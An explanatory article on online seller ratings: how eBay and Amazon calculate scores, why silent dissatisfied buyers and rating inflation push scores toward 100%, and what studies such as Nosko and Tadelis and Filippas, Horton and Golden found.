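# Online seller ratings as measures of trust, and why a score near 100% does not mean full trustworthiness

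## What a seller rating measures

An online marketplace is a website on which independent sellers offer goods to buyers who have usually never met them. The buyer pays before seeing the goods, and so has to rely on the seller to describe the item accurately and to send it. Economists call this asymmetric information, because the seller knows far more than the buyer about the goods and about his or her own intentions. Marketplaces such as eBay, Amazon and Taobao respond by asking buyers to rate their purchases and publishing a summary of the ratings beside the seller's name. A bad sale then puts off future customers as well as the buyer involved.

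The score a marketplace publishes for a seller is nearly always high. In one large set of eBay data, the median seller had 100% positive feedback. How much a buyer can conclude from such a score depends first on how the marketplace calculates it.

### How eBay and Amazon compute their scores

After a purchase on eBay the buyer may leave a positive, neutral or negative rating, with a short comment, and usually has 60 days from delivery to do so. The economists Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, worked with eBay's internal records and give the formulas for the two figures that eBay derives from these ratings. The first is the percent positive:

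percent positive = positives ÷ (positives + neutrals + negatives)

A seller's percent positive covers only the last 12 months and leaves out repeat ratings from the same buyer for purchases in the same calendar week. A seller with 970 positive, 20 neutral and 10 negative ratings has a percent positive of 97.0%. The formula does not count sales that nobody rated.

The second figure, the feedback score, is the number of positives minus the number of negatives, 960 for the same seller. It grows with the volume of trade, so it is a poor guide to quality on its own. A seller with 1,000 positives and no negatives has the same feedback score, 1,000, as a seller with 1,200 positives and 200 negatives, who displeased one rater in seven. Nosko and Tadelis reproduce the displays of two real sellers, one with 96.9% and a feedback score of 317, the other with 99.5% and a score of 44,949, and doubt that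 a newcomer to the site can interpret such numbers. eBay also uses "feedback score" to mean the percentage in *Seller ratings*, a help page for buyers, and the running total in *Feedback profiles*.

Neutral ratings show how much the percentage depends on the rule used to calculate it. In May 2008 eBay included them in the denominator, according to ChannelX's *It's a numbers game* (2008), a trade news site's summary, so a neutral lowered the percentage as much as a negative did. Sellers protested, many because eBay had applied the rule to old ratings and they had lost their 100% scores. ChannelX's *Neutral feedback will not be included in percentages on eBay* (2008) reported that by July eBay had given in and promised to leave neutrals out from late August. For the seller with 970 positives, 20 neutrals and 10 negatives, that change alone raises the percentage from 97.0% to 99.0%, with no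 change in service. In Nosko and Tadelis, whose data start in 2011, neutrals are in the denominator again. Anyone who compares percentages across years needs to know which rule applied.

Some sellers also carry a Top Rated badge, which depends very little on buyers' ratings. Under eBay's *Seller standards policy* for Canada, eBay checks its own transaction records on the 20th of each month. It counts a defect when a seller cancels an order unexpectedly or fails to resolve a complaint that eBay then decides for the buyer. A Top Rated seller may have defects in at most 0.5% of transactions, must have few late shipments, and needs at least 100 sales worth $1,000 over 12 months. eBay uses buyers' feedback only when a parcel has no tracking, by asking the buyer who leaves feedback whether it came on time. The badge therefore draws on sales that nobody rated, which is an advantage over the percentage,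 though a seller's level also depends on how many different buyers the defects affect. In eBay's worked examples, two sellers each cancel 25 orders in 1,000. One drops to Below Standard because the cancellations affected 25 buyers, while the other keeps a better level because only two buyers had placed all 25 orders.

For a star average, each rater picks a whole number from 1 to 5 and the platform takes the mean, so the score reflects how satisfied raters were as well as whether they were satisfied. If every customer gives a seller four stars, the average is 4.0, but Amazon's percentage for the same seller would be 100% positive. Amazon counts four and five stars as positive, three as neutral, and one or two as negative, as Susan explained in a post on Amazon's forum for sellers. For the stars it shows beside products, Amazon gives more weight to newer reviews and to those from confirmed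 purchasers. eBay collects stars for description, communication, postage time and postage cost, but Nosko and Tadelis found from the site's logs that fewer than 1% of buyers ever open the page that lists them.

Amazon and eBay have both recently changed how seller ratings are produced. In August 2025 Amazon began to accept star ratings of sellers without a written comment. Many of the additional ratings in its trials came from satisfied customers who had previously written nothing, so Amazon's *Update to seller feedback experience* (2025) told sellers that average scores might rise. By eBay's count in the same month, only about one buyer in three left feedback, compared with roughly 65% in the data of Nosko and Tadelis. eBay now enters many of the missing ratings itself. If a tracked parcel arrives on time and seven days pass without a rating or a complaint, eBay enters a positive rating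 on the buyer's behalf, which is replaced if the buyer later leaves one. eBay extended this practice beyond new sellers in Britain at the end of April 2025, and also announced it to Australian sellers in *Get recognised for great service*.

These automatic positives count towards the percentage, as eBay's *Updates to Feedback* confirms. Suppose a seller makes 1,000 sales, 333 buyers leave ratings, and 10 of those ratings are neutral or negative. The percent positive is 97.0%. If eBay adds positives for 600 of the unrated sales, it rises to 98.9%. Each added positive means that a parcel arrived on time and the buyer did not complain, but it is very weak evidence that the item matched its description, because a disappointed buyer may have put up with the item.

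### Trust and trustworthiness

Buyers want to learn from seller ratings whether a seller is trustworthy, although people often describe the ratings as measures of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats trust as an attitude towards someone we hope will be trustworthy, and trustworthiness as a property of that person. Either can exist without the other, as when buyers trust a swindler or avoid an honest newcomer who has no ratings. A high score raises buyers' trust whether or not the seller deserves it, so people's reliance on scores is not evidence that the scores are accurate.

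From here on, trustworthiness means how reliably a party does what it promised, including when the stakes are high and cheating would be profitable. The last condition matters because whoever trusts is vulnerable to loss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* includes this vulnerability in its first approximation of trust. Suppose a seller has delivered 500 phone cases at $8 each and now lists a camera for $2,000. The ratings record what happened with the phone cases. To use them to predict the camera sale, a buyer has to assume that the seller will behave the same way when keeping the money would bring in 250 times as much. That assumption may well be correct, but the 500 ratings don't test it, because an honest seller and one who delivered only because $8 wasn't worth losing the account would have produced the same record.

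A seller's good record is also partly a result of the site's rules. The security writer Schneier, in *AI and Trust* (2023), distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on a person's intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers will behave predictably because laws and technology constrain them. His example is the taxi service Uber, where the driver and passenger don't know each other and both rely on surveillance and star rankings. Much of eBay works this way too. A seller who knows that eBay will step in and decide a dispute has good reason to settle it first, whatever his or her character. The rules' influence on the record hardly matters to a buyer who deals under the same rules, but it matters a good deal once a seller proposes to complete the sale privately, off the site.

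### Scales that bend and scales that merge

Even if a buyer cares only about a seller's past reliability at ordinary stakes, the score may not be proportional to it. The relationship between trustworthiness and score can be non-linear, meaning that equal increases in trustworthiness do not produce equal increases in the score.

An invented case makes this concrete. A seller gets each order right with probability t. When an order goes wrong the seller has one chance to put it right, again succeeds with probability t, and the buyer leaves a negative rating only if the second attempt fails too. A negative then takes two failures in a row, which happen with probability (1 − t)², so if every buyer leaves a rating the long-run score s is

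s = 1 − (1 − t)²

A seller who gets 80% of orders right at the first attempt scores 96%. Getting 90% right raises the score to 99%, and getting every order right raises it to 100%.

Because the score s always rises with reliability t, each score corresponds to exactly one level of reliability, which a buyer can calculate as t = 1 − √(1 − s). A displayed score of 99% means a reliability of 90%, and 96% means 80%. The conversion is exact only for the long-run score, and it magnifies chance variation in scores near 100%. Among 100 ratings, two negatives convert to a reliability of about 86%, one negative to 90%, and none to 100%, so a single buyer's bad mood can lower the estimate by four or ten points. This effect shrinks as the number of ratings grows.

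The mapping from sellers' practices to scores is not injective, meaning that different practices can produce the same score. Suppose one seller gets 90% of orders right the first time and scores 99% by fixing most of the rest before buyers leave negative ratings. A second seller gets 99% of orders right but never offers a replacement, so every failed order brings a negative rating, and the score is also 99%. A buyer who sees only the score cannot tell whether the first parcel will be wrong one time in 100 or one time in ten. No formula or number of further ratings can separate the two cases, because both sellers would still have the same score. The buyer would need other information, such as the seller's policy on replacements.

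Rounding has the same effect on a smaller scale. Amazon rounds seller percentages to the nearest whole number. In Susan's example, 1,001 positive ratings out of 1,020 appear as 98%, but so would any count from 995 to 1,004, so the number of customers who were less than satisfied could be anywhere from 16 to 25. Buyers know that rounding changes the score by at most half a percentage point, but there is no such limit on the effect of hidden differences in how sellers get their ratings.

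### An argument about trust near 100%

In June 2014, a thread on LessWrong, a discussion forum, applied both of these terms to seller ratings. Qiaochu Yuan, whose question started the thread, suggested that trust differs from most resources, which matter less the more of them a person has. An extra $1,000, for example, means more to someone with nothing than to someone with $100,000. Yuan argued that a society in which people keep their contracts 80% of the time is less than 80% as good as one in which they always do, because most of the benefit, such as cheaper transactions, arrives only when people are close to 100% trustworthy.

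One commenter doubted this and asked what practical difference there is between 97%, 99% and 100% positive ratings on eBay or Amazon. The commenter suggested that trust becomes much more useful at some tipping point, after which further increases add little. Someone replied that the example confused two scales, ratings and trust. A 100% rating on Amazon is only a bit better than 99%, and it is not 100% trust, since the rating can still be "hacked or 'optimized'". Someone agreed that the mapping between Amazon ratings and actual trustworthiness is quite non-linear. The next commenter said that non-linearity alone would not be a problem, but that the mapping is not injective, meaning that sellers who differ in trustworthiness can have the same rating. Nobody in the thread offered data, so the exchange is best read as a precise hypothesis about ratings.

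A simple calculation can test Yuan's claim. If a project needs ten dealings with ten different parties to all succeed, and each party is independently reliable with probability p, the project succeeds with probability p¹⁰. That is 10.7% when each party is 80% reliable, 12.2% at 81%, 90.4% at 99%, and 100% at 100%. Raising reliability from 80% to 81% therefore adds about 1.4 percentage points to the project's chance of success, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds 9.6, nearly seven times as much.

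The curve behind these figures gets steeper throughout, with no tipping point. A tipping point appears once people have to decide yes or no. If the partners go ahead only when the chance of success is at least 50%, each must be about 93.3% reliable, and a society slightly below that level gets no such projects. Yuan is right about the odds, but the objection has some force as an account of how people decide.

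Yuan's result depends on the dealings being linked. For ten unrelated purchases, going from 80% to 81% raises the expected number of good ones by 0.1, and so does going from 99% to 100%. Somebody who buys one second-hand paperback can therefore treat 98% and 99% as much the same, but a business that depends on ten suppliers at once cannot. Even if percent positive were a perfect record of reliability, the chance that all ten succeed when each displays 98% on Amazon could be anywhere between 78% and 86%, depending on their scores before rounding.

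### From conduct to display

A seller's score is produced in six steps: conduct, experience, decision to rate, rating given, averaging and display. Someone selling a second-hand lamp, for example, may describe it honestly or leave out a crack, and may pack it well or badly. The buyer's experience depends on this conduct, but also on the courier and on what the buyer is able to notice; few people can recognise a good counterfeit. The buyer then decides whether to rate the purchase. A buyer who does has to reduce the experience to positive, neutral or negative, or to a number of stars, and may later change the rating at the seller's request. The platform combines the ratings under its own rules about which ones count, for how long and with what weight. It then rounds the result and displays it, with or without a badge.

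Any of these steps can distort the scale or give two different sellers the same score, and several let sellers raise their score without becoming more reliable. On eBay, the third step alone removes about two in three sales from the record that buyers themselves create, according to the company's figure for 2025.

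## How unhappy buyers who stay silent raise the score

A seller's percentage score is distorted when buyers' decisions to leave a rating depend on how the purchase went, which is known as reporting bias. On eBay this bias has mostly favoured sellers, because disappointed buyers have tended to say nothing, partly for fear that the seller would retaliate. If satisfied and dissatisfied buyers withheld ratings equally often, the score would be based on fewer ratings but would still be right on average.

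### From satisfied buyers to percent positive

Suppose that a share q of a seller's transactions goes well. Satisfied buyers leave a rating with probability g, and it is always positive. Dissatisfied buyers leave one with probability b, and it is always neutral or negative. If a seller makes 1,000 sales and satisfies 80% of the buyers, and if g is 70% and b is 5%, then the 800 satisfied buyers leave 560 positive ratings and the 200 dissatisfied buyers leave 10 others. The percent positive is 560 ÷ 570, or 98.2%. In general:

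percent positive = qg ÷ (qg + (1 − q)b)

The table gives the result for four sellers, with g at 70% throughout.

| Buyers satisfied (q) | Score if 70% of unhappy buyers rate | Score if 5% rate | Score if 2.2% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 93.3% | 97.0% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

When unhappy buyers rate as often as happy ones, the score equals q, the share of satisfied buyers. When only 5% of unhappy buyers leave a rating, large differences in satisfaction produce small differences in the score. Going from 80% to 90% satisfied buyers halves the number of disappointed customers but adds only one percentage point to the score. A seller who disappoints half of all customers still scores 93.3%.

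The bend is easier to understand in terms of odds. A seller who satisfies 80% of buyers has four happy customers for each unhappy one. Happy customers are 14 times as likely to rate (70% against 5%), so the seller collects 56 positive ratings for each one that is not positive. For a seller who satisfies 90%, the figure is 126. That is more than twice as many, but 56 out of 57 and 126 out of 127 are both close to 100%. In *Ask More, Hear Less*, a study of game reviews, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) state the general rule that multiplying every product's odds of a positive review by the same factor greater than one keeps the products in order but shrinks the gaps between those scoring above 50%.

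Since the distortion preserves the order of scores, a reader who knew the factor could undo it. With a factor of 14, a score of 99% means that about 88% of buyers were satisfied, and 98% means about 78%, so this one-point difference in score reflects a difference of about ten points in satisfaction. The reader needs to know only the ratio of g to b. If both rates were a tenth as high, the long-run score would be the same, but estimating it equally well would take ten times as many sales.

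The factor varies between sellers, so sellers with different satisfaction rates can have the same score. A seller who satisfies 80% of buyers, and whose unhappy buyers rate only 2.2% of the time, shows 99.2%. So does a seller who satisfies 90% and whose unhappy buyers rate 5% of the time, although the first disappoints twice the share of buyers. A seller can make unhappy buyers less likely to rate by answering complaints charmingly, or by selling things so cheap that buyers don't mind a faulty one.

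### What two-way ratings revealed about silent buyers

g and b are hard to measure because nobody records the experience of a buyer who says nothing. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, the information-systems researchers Dellarocas and Wood (2006) found a way to estimate it from the ratings sellers gave. They collected 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from April to September 2002, when buyers and sellers could still rate each other freely. Buyers had rated 68% of the auctions, and 99% of their ratings were positive.

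In each auction, the buyer and the seller could each leave a positive, neutral or negative rating, or none at all, which makes 16 combinations. Dellarocas and Wood assumed that traders either reported their experience honestly or stayed silent, which let them write an equation for the frequency of each combination. For example, the share of auctions with two positive ratings is the probability that both parties were satisfied, times the probability that a satisfied buyer rates, times the probability that a satisfied seller rates. The 16 equations contain 15 unknowns: nine probabilities for the possible pairs of experiences (good, mediocre or bad on each side) and six for whether a buyer or seller with a given experience leaves a rating. They then looked for the values most likely to have produced the observed frequencies.

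In their counts, buyers were much more likely to stay silent when the seller reported trouble. They left no rating in 26% of auctions where the seller had left a positive one, and in 71% where the seller had left a neutral or negative one. Part of the gap arises because most of the sellers' negative ratings concerned buyers who never paid and therefore had received nothing to rate.

Under this first model, an estimated 81.5% of buyers were satisfied. A second model also used the order and timing of the ratings, because good transactions are usually settled sooner than bad ones, and allowed one party's rating to influence the other's. Its estimates were 78.9% satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied. If the seller had not yet rated them, satisfied buyers left a rating 68% of the time and mildly dissatisfied buyers 2.6% of the time. The rate for all dissatisfied buyers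 works out at about 5%, so the values of g and b in the example above are close to what Dellarocas and Wood estimated for real traders.

Very dissatisfied buyers, by contrast, rated an estimated 79% of the time, though there were so few of them that the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 97%. A high score is therefore better evidence against frequent severe failures than against frequent mild ones. If two sellers each satisfy 90% of buyers, the estimated rates give a score of 99.6% to the one whose failures are all mild and 88.6% to the one whose failures are all severe. In 2002, a seller who often kept the money and sent nothing would soon have had a visibly bad percentage, but one whose coins were regularly a little worse than described would not.

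The estimate that a fifth of buyers were mildly dissatisfied is uncertain. Buyers left only 163 neutral ratings in the whole data set, so the figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions, and the researchers had no survey of silent buyers to check it against. Some buyers were dissatisfied because they had misunderstood how eBay works, which wasn't the seller's fault. The method also needs ratings from both buyers and sellers, so it stopped working on eBay in 2008, when the company stopped letting sellers leave negative ratings.

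In 2002, a seller could also influence which buyers left ratings, and so widen the gap between g and b, by giving buyers a positive rating first. After receiving one, satisfied buyers left ratings at about 3.3 times their previous pace, and mildly dissatisfied buyers at little more than a third of theirs. The published version, Dellarocas and Wood (2008), is more careful than the draft and describes the results as "consistent with" such reciprocation.

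Whether unhappy buyers leave a rating also depends on the ratings they can already see. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2021), in *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets?*, studied negative ratings that eBay buyers had posted by mistake and later withdrew. They looked at sales made before the mistaken rating appeared, so the seller could not have changed the service in response to it. Buyers who rated those sales while the mistake was visible were about one percentage point more likely to leave a negative rating, a large increase on the usual 1.5%. Conversely, a spotless record makes the next unhappy buyer less likely to leave a rating, so the scores of two equally reliable sellers can drift apart after one of them receives an unlucky rating.

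### Complaints that never became ratings

Nosko and Tadelis used eBay's internal records, which contain complaints that the public never sees, so they did not have to infer dissatisfaction from the other party's rating. Among the sellers in their data, percent positive had a mean of 99.3% and a median of 100%. A score of 98% was at about the tenth percentile, so roughly nine sellers in ten did better.

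Scores this high do not prove that anything is wrong. *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay*, a commentary on the study from the economics blog Digitopoly, points out that a perfectly working system would also produce them. If buyers avoided every seller with a blemished record, those sellers would go out of business and only sellers with scores near 100% would remain.

The complaints help separate the two explanations. Buyers completed over 44 million transactions on eBay's American site in October 2011. They left negative feedback on 0.39% of them but opened a formal dispute over more than 1%, although a dispute takes far more effort than a negative rating. Even if every buyer who left a negative rating also opened a dispute, more than a quarter of a million disputes that month had no matching negative rating. Some of those buyers may have left a neutral rating, and a refund may have satisfied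 others. Still, most purchases that went badly enough to cause a formal dispute left no negative rating on the seller's record.

### Counting the silent sales

Nosko and Tadelis therefore built a measure in which silence lowers the score. The effective percent positive is the number of positive ratings divided by all transactions, rated or not. They illustrate it with two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, giving both a 99% positive rating and a feedback score of 98. Seller A had 120 transactions and seller B had 150, so A's effective percent positive is 82.5% and B's is 66%. eBay did not publish the number of transactions, so buyers could not calculate the measure.

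In the notation used above, effective percent positive is q × g. Dissatisfied buyers lower it equally whether they complain or keep quiet, so b does not affect it. The score also rises in a straight line with q, without the earlier bend. With g at 70%, each extra point of satisfaction adds 0.7 points, so sellers who satisfy 80%, 90% and 95% of buyers score 56%, 63% and 66.5%. The real scores were correspondingly spread out, with a mean of 64% and a median of 67%.

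The new weakness is that g, the share of satisfied buyers who leave a rating, is unknown. Nosko and Tadelis regard B as the worse seller, and they are right if g is 90% for both sellers, because A then satisfied 110 of 120 buyers and B only 110 of 150. But the records would be the same if both sellers satisfied 92% of their buyers and B's satisfied buyers, being busier, rated 72% of the time instead of 90%. The records alone are therefore not enough to tell whether B is the worse seller.

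Across all sellers, the correlation between percent positive and effective percent positive was only 0.2, where 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion. If g and b were the same for all sellers, both measures would rank sellers the same way, apart from chance. The low correlation suggests that buyers' willingness to rate differs a good deal from seller to seller. We can't tell from this whether sellers with many silent buyers are worse or just have quieter customers, so Nosko and Tadelis looked at what buyers did next.

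The study followed 935,326 people who joined eBay in 2011, covering some 15 million purchases up to May 2014. Buyers who bought from a seller in the top quarter by effective percent positive (66.8% or more) were about four percentage points more likely to buy on eBay again within 180 days than those who bought from the bottom quarter (below 51.7%). The comparison allows for price, product category, the buyer's experience and the seller's visible scores. Purchases from sellers with a higher effective percent positive were also less likely to end in a negative rating, a dispute or low stars. Overall, 3.39% of purchases ended in at least one of these.

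Once the analysis included the effective measure, however, buyers who had chosen a seller with a 100% positive score were slightly less likely to return to eBay. Nosko and Tadelis attribute this to the kind of buyer, since someone who distrusts eBay and plans a single purchase may insist on a perfect score, while a regular buyer takes more risks. Buyers could not choose sellers by the effective measure because they couldn't see it.

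### The search experiment

eBay then let the researchers test the measure in its search results. From 14 December 2011 to 2 January 2012, a random 10% of traffic on the American site received results that placed sellers with a higher effective percent positive nearer the top. The researchers analysed users whom they could assign cleanly to one version, 1,258,455 with the changed ranking and 11,486,810 with the usual one.

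The change was mild, raising the average effective percent positive of the sellers buyers chose from 61.57% to 62.27%. Buyers were as likely as before to complete a purchase, so the new order did not seem to make it harder to find what they wanted. Within 180 days, 61.85% of the users who had the new ranking bought again, compared with 61.55% of the others.

That difference shrank to 0.1 points when Nosko and Tadelis took account of the users' past purchases and their searching during the experiment. Despite random assignment, the group with the changed ranking happened to contain slightly keener buyers, who seem to account for most of the raw difference. The smaller figure is therefore safer, and it is still larger than chance would easily produce. It also fits the purchase records of the people who joined in 2011. In both the experiment and those records, one extra point of effective percent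 positive goes with an increase of about 0.15 points in the probability that the buyer returns.

The changed ranking affected new buyers more than experienced ones. It raised the share who returned by 0.25 percentage points among people with at most four earlier purchases, but by only 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, among those with 60 or more. Nosko and Tadelis explain this as learning, because a newcomer judges the whole site by one bad purchase while someone with a hundred good ones treats it as an exception. The experienced group also had less room to improve, since 88% of them came back anyway. In the records of the 2011 newcomers, the seller's effective score mattered most at the third purchase and hardly at all after the thousandth.

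The experiment is good evidence that, on average across millions of purchases, more silence from buyers indicates worse service. It is much weaker evidence about any single seller, whose customers may simply be busy.

### Other reasons for silence

Hui and colleagues dispute that silence means disappointment. They argue that people rate when a purchase differs from what the seller's record led them to expect, and otherwise stay silent. A buyer who chooses a seller with 1,000 positive ratings and has a good experience has nothing to add. If so, effective percent positive should fall as a seller's record grows, even when service stays the same. It does fall, but only slightly. For new eBay sellers, the share of buyers who rated fell from around 70% on the first sale to 66% on the 86th, and about 2.8 points of that decline remained after the researchers controlled for differences between sellers,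 products and buyers. By comparison, the gap between sellers at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 15 points.

They also suggest that the scores may not be very biased overall. That is hard to reconcile with the disputes of October 2011, unless a great many of them ended to the buyer's satisfaction. Their explanation is more convincing for ordinary purchases that buyers left unrated, such as a phone case that arrived on time, than for purchases that went wrong.

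On some platforms the silent customers are the happier ones. In October 2019 the games shop Steam began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. Chen and colleagues compared reviews written just before and just after the three-hour mark, using 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. With the prompt in place, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just after the mark as just before it, and the share of positive reviews just after it rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the share just before. The players who reviewed because of the prompt were more favourable than those who volunteered. However, someone who has played for three hours probably likes the game, and the prompt never reached players who gave up sooner.

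The same study shows how little scores crowded near 100% move when quality changes. Before the prompt was introduced, a 10-point fall in a game's early reviews went with a fall of about 7 points in the reviews written just after three hours. Afterwards, it went with a fall of less than 2. This was partly because scores flatten out near 100%, and partly because the prompted players reacted less to changes in the game. Chen and colleagues found no clear loss of information in the reviews as a whole, because the larger number of reviews made up for the weaker reaction. Even so, readers who still expected scores to move as much as before would have missed most of the bad months.

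Counting silent buyers would hardly work on Amazon, because so few buyers leave ratings. An Amazon moderator quoted in *eBay Automated Feedback Gives Amazon Sellers Ideas* (Steiner, 2026) called a seller feedback rate of around 0.5% typical. One seller had four ratings from 805 orders, so the effective percent positive was 0.5% at best, and two more positive ratings would raise it by half. Another had shipped 3,000 orders in a year and received a single rating, which was negative. The usual formula gives that seller a percent positive of zero, which is almost no information about the other 2,999 customers.

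A platform can use other records to tell which silent buyers were unhappy and which were just busy. In *Canary in the e-Commerce Coal Mine*, Masterov, Mayer and Tadelis searched the messages that eBay buyers sent to sellers after a purchase, looking for words associated with a bad experience. The share of a seller's messages that contained such words predicted whether the seller's customers would stop buying on eBay. A buyer who writes to ask where the parcel is and then leaves no rating is probably unhappy.

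### Showing buyers the silence

Dellarocas and Wood recommend making buyers' silence visible by adding the number of unrated transactions to every trader's profile. Nosko and Tadelis advise eBay not to display effective percent positive, but to use it to rank search results without showing it to buyers. One of their reasons is that buyers would not know how to interpret it. A score of 88% would look mediocre to anyone used to seeing 99%, even though it is far above the average of 64%.

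Their other reason is that sellers would start to pester silent buyers. Since the measure equals q × g, a seller can raise it by improving the service or by nagging satisfied customers until more of them rate, and nagging is easier. A reader of the Digitopoly commentary added that disappointed buyers have used silence to avoid being impolite, and that fewer would do so once everyone knew that it counted as criticism. The objection is strong because the evidence for the measure comes from years when sellers had no reason to influence it. Ranking sellers in secret avoids the problem, but buyers then have to trust eBay's judgement of sellers without being able to check it.

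eBay has since gone the other way with the automatic positive ratings it now enters for tracked, punctual deliveries. Suppose that every unrated sale qualified. The percent positive would then be 1 − (1 − q)b, and with b at 5%, a seller who satisfies 80% of buyers would show 99.0% instead of 98.2%, while one who satisfies 95% would show 99.75% instead of 99.6%. The gap between them would shrink from 1.4 points to 0.75. A buyer who returns the item or reports a problem cancels the automatic rating, but the sale then goes back to being unrated and does not count against the seller. In Australia eBay does not notify buyers when it enters a rating for them. On the British site each automatic rating carries the message "Order completed successfully - tracked and on time", so a patient reader of the comments can still pick out the ones that no buyer wrote.

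## Why ratings crowd toward the top of the scale

Buyers who do leave a rating often give a higher one than they think the seller deserves. Some fear a bad rating in return, some don't want to damage another person's income, and some have learned that anything below the maximum comes across as an insult. This leniency can grow over the years, causing rating inflation, a rise in scores that doesn't reflect better service.

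### Retaliation, sympathy and custom

Until May 2008, an eBay seller could retaliate against a buyer who left a bad rating by leaving one in return. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) examined electronics sales from the last months of that system. When a buyer rated first and left a negative or neutral rating, the seller also left a negative or neutral rating in 37% of cases, compared with 0.04% when the buyer's rating was positive.

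A failed sale may annoy both sides, so the gap alone does not prove retaliation. The order of the ratings is stronger evidence. When a buyer left a negative or neutral rating, 88% of sellers who rated afterward also gave one, compared with only 8% of sellers who had rated first. Sellers who expected trouble may have waited to rate, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

Still, the buyer and seller rarely both left bad ratings. Sterner (2026), in the research survey *Biases in online reputation systems*, cites Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, who found that this happened in less than 1.2% of the sales that both parties rated. The threat of retaliation mattered more than retaliation itself, because buyers who expected it left a better rating or none at all. A bad rating could hurt buyers because many of them also sold on eBay, which combined the ratings they received as buyers and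 as sellers.

Sympathy can inflate ratings even when the person being rated can't retaliate. This is most likely when the buyer can't tell who is to blame, as when a lamp arrives broken and either the seller or the courier may be at fault. *Inflated Reputations*, a laboratory experiment, reproduced this situation by preventing buyers from reliably telling what sellers had sent from what arrived. Buyers rated leniently, which made the ratings less informative. The leniency and the uncertainty together also made sellers less trustworthy.

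Custom then determines which ratings count as unkind. On Uber, nearly 90% of standard rides in Chicago in early 2017 received five stars, and both drivers and riders take four as a complaint. The news site Quartz reported that Uber had decided to make riders explain any rating below five stars, which reinforced the custom. Raters seem to pick up such habits from other users. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, an exploratory study of reviewers on one platform, divided their careers into newcomer, inflator and veteran phases and found that newcomers were less likely to inflate their ratings.

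### From 33% to 85% perfect ratings

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that average ratings rose in all five online marketplaces it examined. It studied one of them in detail, a site where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) identifies the site as Upwork. Employers there rate six aspects of a freelancer's work from 1 to 5, and the site combines these ratings into one score.

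The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. About half a star of that increase came in 2007. The share of jobs with a perfect five rose from 33% to 85%. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), the working paper version of the published article, gives the length of this change as six years, although its data cover more than nine.

Missing ratings are a less likely explanation here than on eBay, because 81.8% of employers left a rating. A change in who used the site does not explain the rise, because ratings rose in much the same way among first-time employers, first-time freelancers, jobs worth less than $100 and jobs worth more than $1,000. In one of the other marketplaces, the platform assigns each customer a nearby provider, so the rise there cannot come from customers getting better at choosing.

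The work may also have improved, perhaps because freelancers gained experience or the site became better at matching them with jobs. To separate improvement from leniency, the researchers needed a second measure of employers' satisfaction that was less prone to inflation.

### Private answers and written comments

For a time the site also asked employers whether they would hire the same person again for a similar project, and promised not to show the answers to freelancers or other employers. Of those who replied, 6.6% chose "Definitely Not". Among the employers who chose that answer, 28.4% publicly gave the freelancer four stars or more, and 15.7% gave more than 4.75. Employers hardly ever gave a good private answer and a bad public rating.

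Those 28.4% are less than 2% of everyone who replied, so they alone could not raise the site's average by much. But a further 8.3% answered "Probably Not", and more than two-thirds of them also gave around four stars or more in public. Across both groups, about half of the privately unhappy employers gave good public ratings.

In June 2014 the site changed the private question to a scale from 0 to 10, so trends in private and public ratings could be compared. Over the next nine months the average private score fell while the average public rating rose slightly, and the gap between them widened by 3.5 percentage points relative to their starting values. The same employers gave both scores for the same jobs, so an increase in their satisfaction would have raised both.

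Nine months is too short a period to explain a rise that took years, so Filippas and colleagues turned to the comments that employers wrote beside their stars. They trained a statistical model on 1,492 early reviews to predict the star rating from the wording. Applied to later comments, the model estimates what early raters would have given for equally warm words. The actual average went from 3.96 to 4.86, but the predicted average reached only 4.25. The inflated part is therefore

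(4.86 − 4.25) ÷ (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 68%

A larger set of training reviews from a later period gave an estimate of 56.6%. Both figures suggest that over half of the rise was inflation and that the rest reflects happier employers. The team's earlier paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put the share due to inflation at 35–45% or more.

If employers also began to write more generously, the method understates inflation, because it counts the warmer wording as real satisfaction. The method could also overstate inflation, because an imperfect model's estimates tend toward the average of its training reviews and so may miss some real improvement.

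Comparing ratings given with the same wording avoids that second problem. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Ratings given with stock praise such as "good job" also rose. Unless "terrible" became a milder word over those seven years, employers were giving an extra star to work they disliked just as much.

### How leniency spreads

Leniency alone explains why ratings are high, but not why they rise. The usual explanation for the rise is that as the average goes up, a given rating becomes more harmful. When the average is 3.7, a four-star rating does not hurt a freelancer. As more employers give five stars, four stars begins to put off future clients, so considerate employers stop giving it. This raises the average further, and eventually even a 4.5 puts clients off.

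The working paper also contains a mathematical model, which has only two ratings, good and bad. An employer who receives bad work can report it or give a good rating anyway. Honesty brings the employer a benefit b, such as the satisfaction of helping others. A bad rating lowers the freelancer's next wage by an amount Δw, and the employer feels a fraction c of that loss through guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. The employer hides the bad work when

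c × Δw ≥ b

Employers differ in c, so some remain honest while others do not. Δw depends on how many are honest, because future employers know that some good ratings are undeserved and adjust what they pay.

In one of the paper's illustrations, half of the freelancers are strong and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half are weak and succeed 20% of the time. A success is worth 1 and a failure nothing, and employers pay what they expect the work to be worth. If every employer rates honestly, a freelancer earns 0.68 after a good rating and 0.32 after a bad one, a penalty of 0.36. If nearly every employer hides bad work, a good rating carries almost no information, and the wage after it falls to about 0.50. The rare bad rating still means a failed job, so the wage after it stays at 0.32 and the penalty shrinks to about 0.18.

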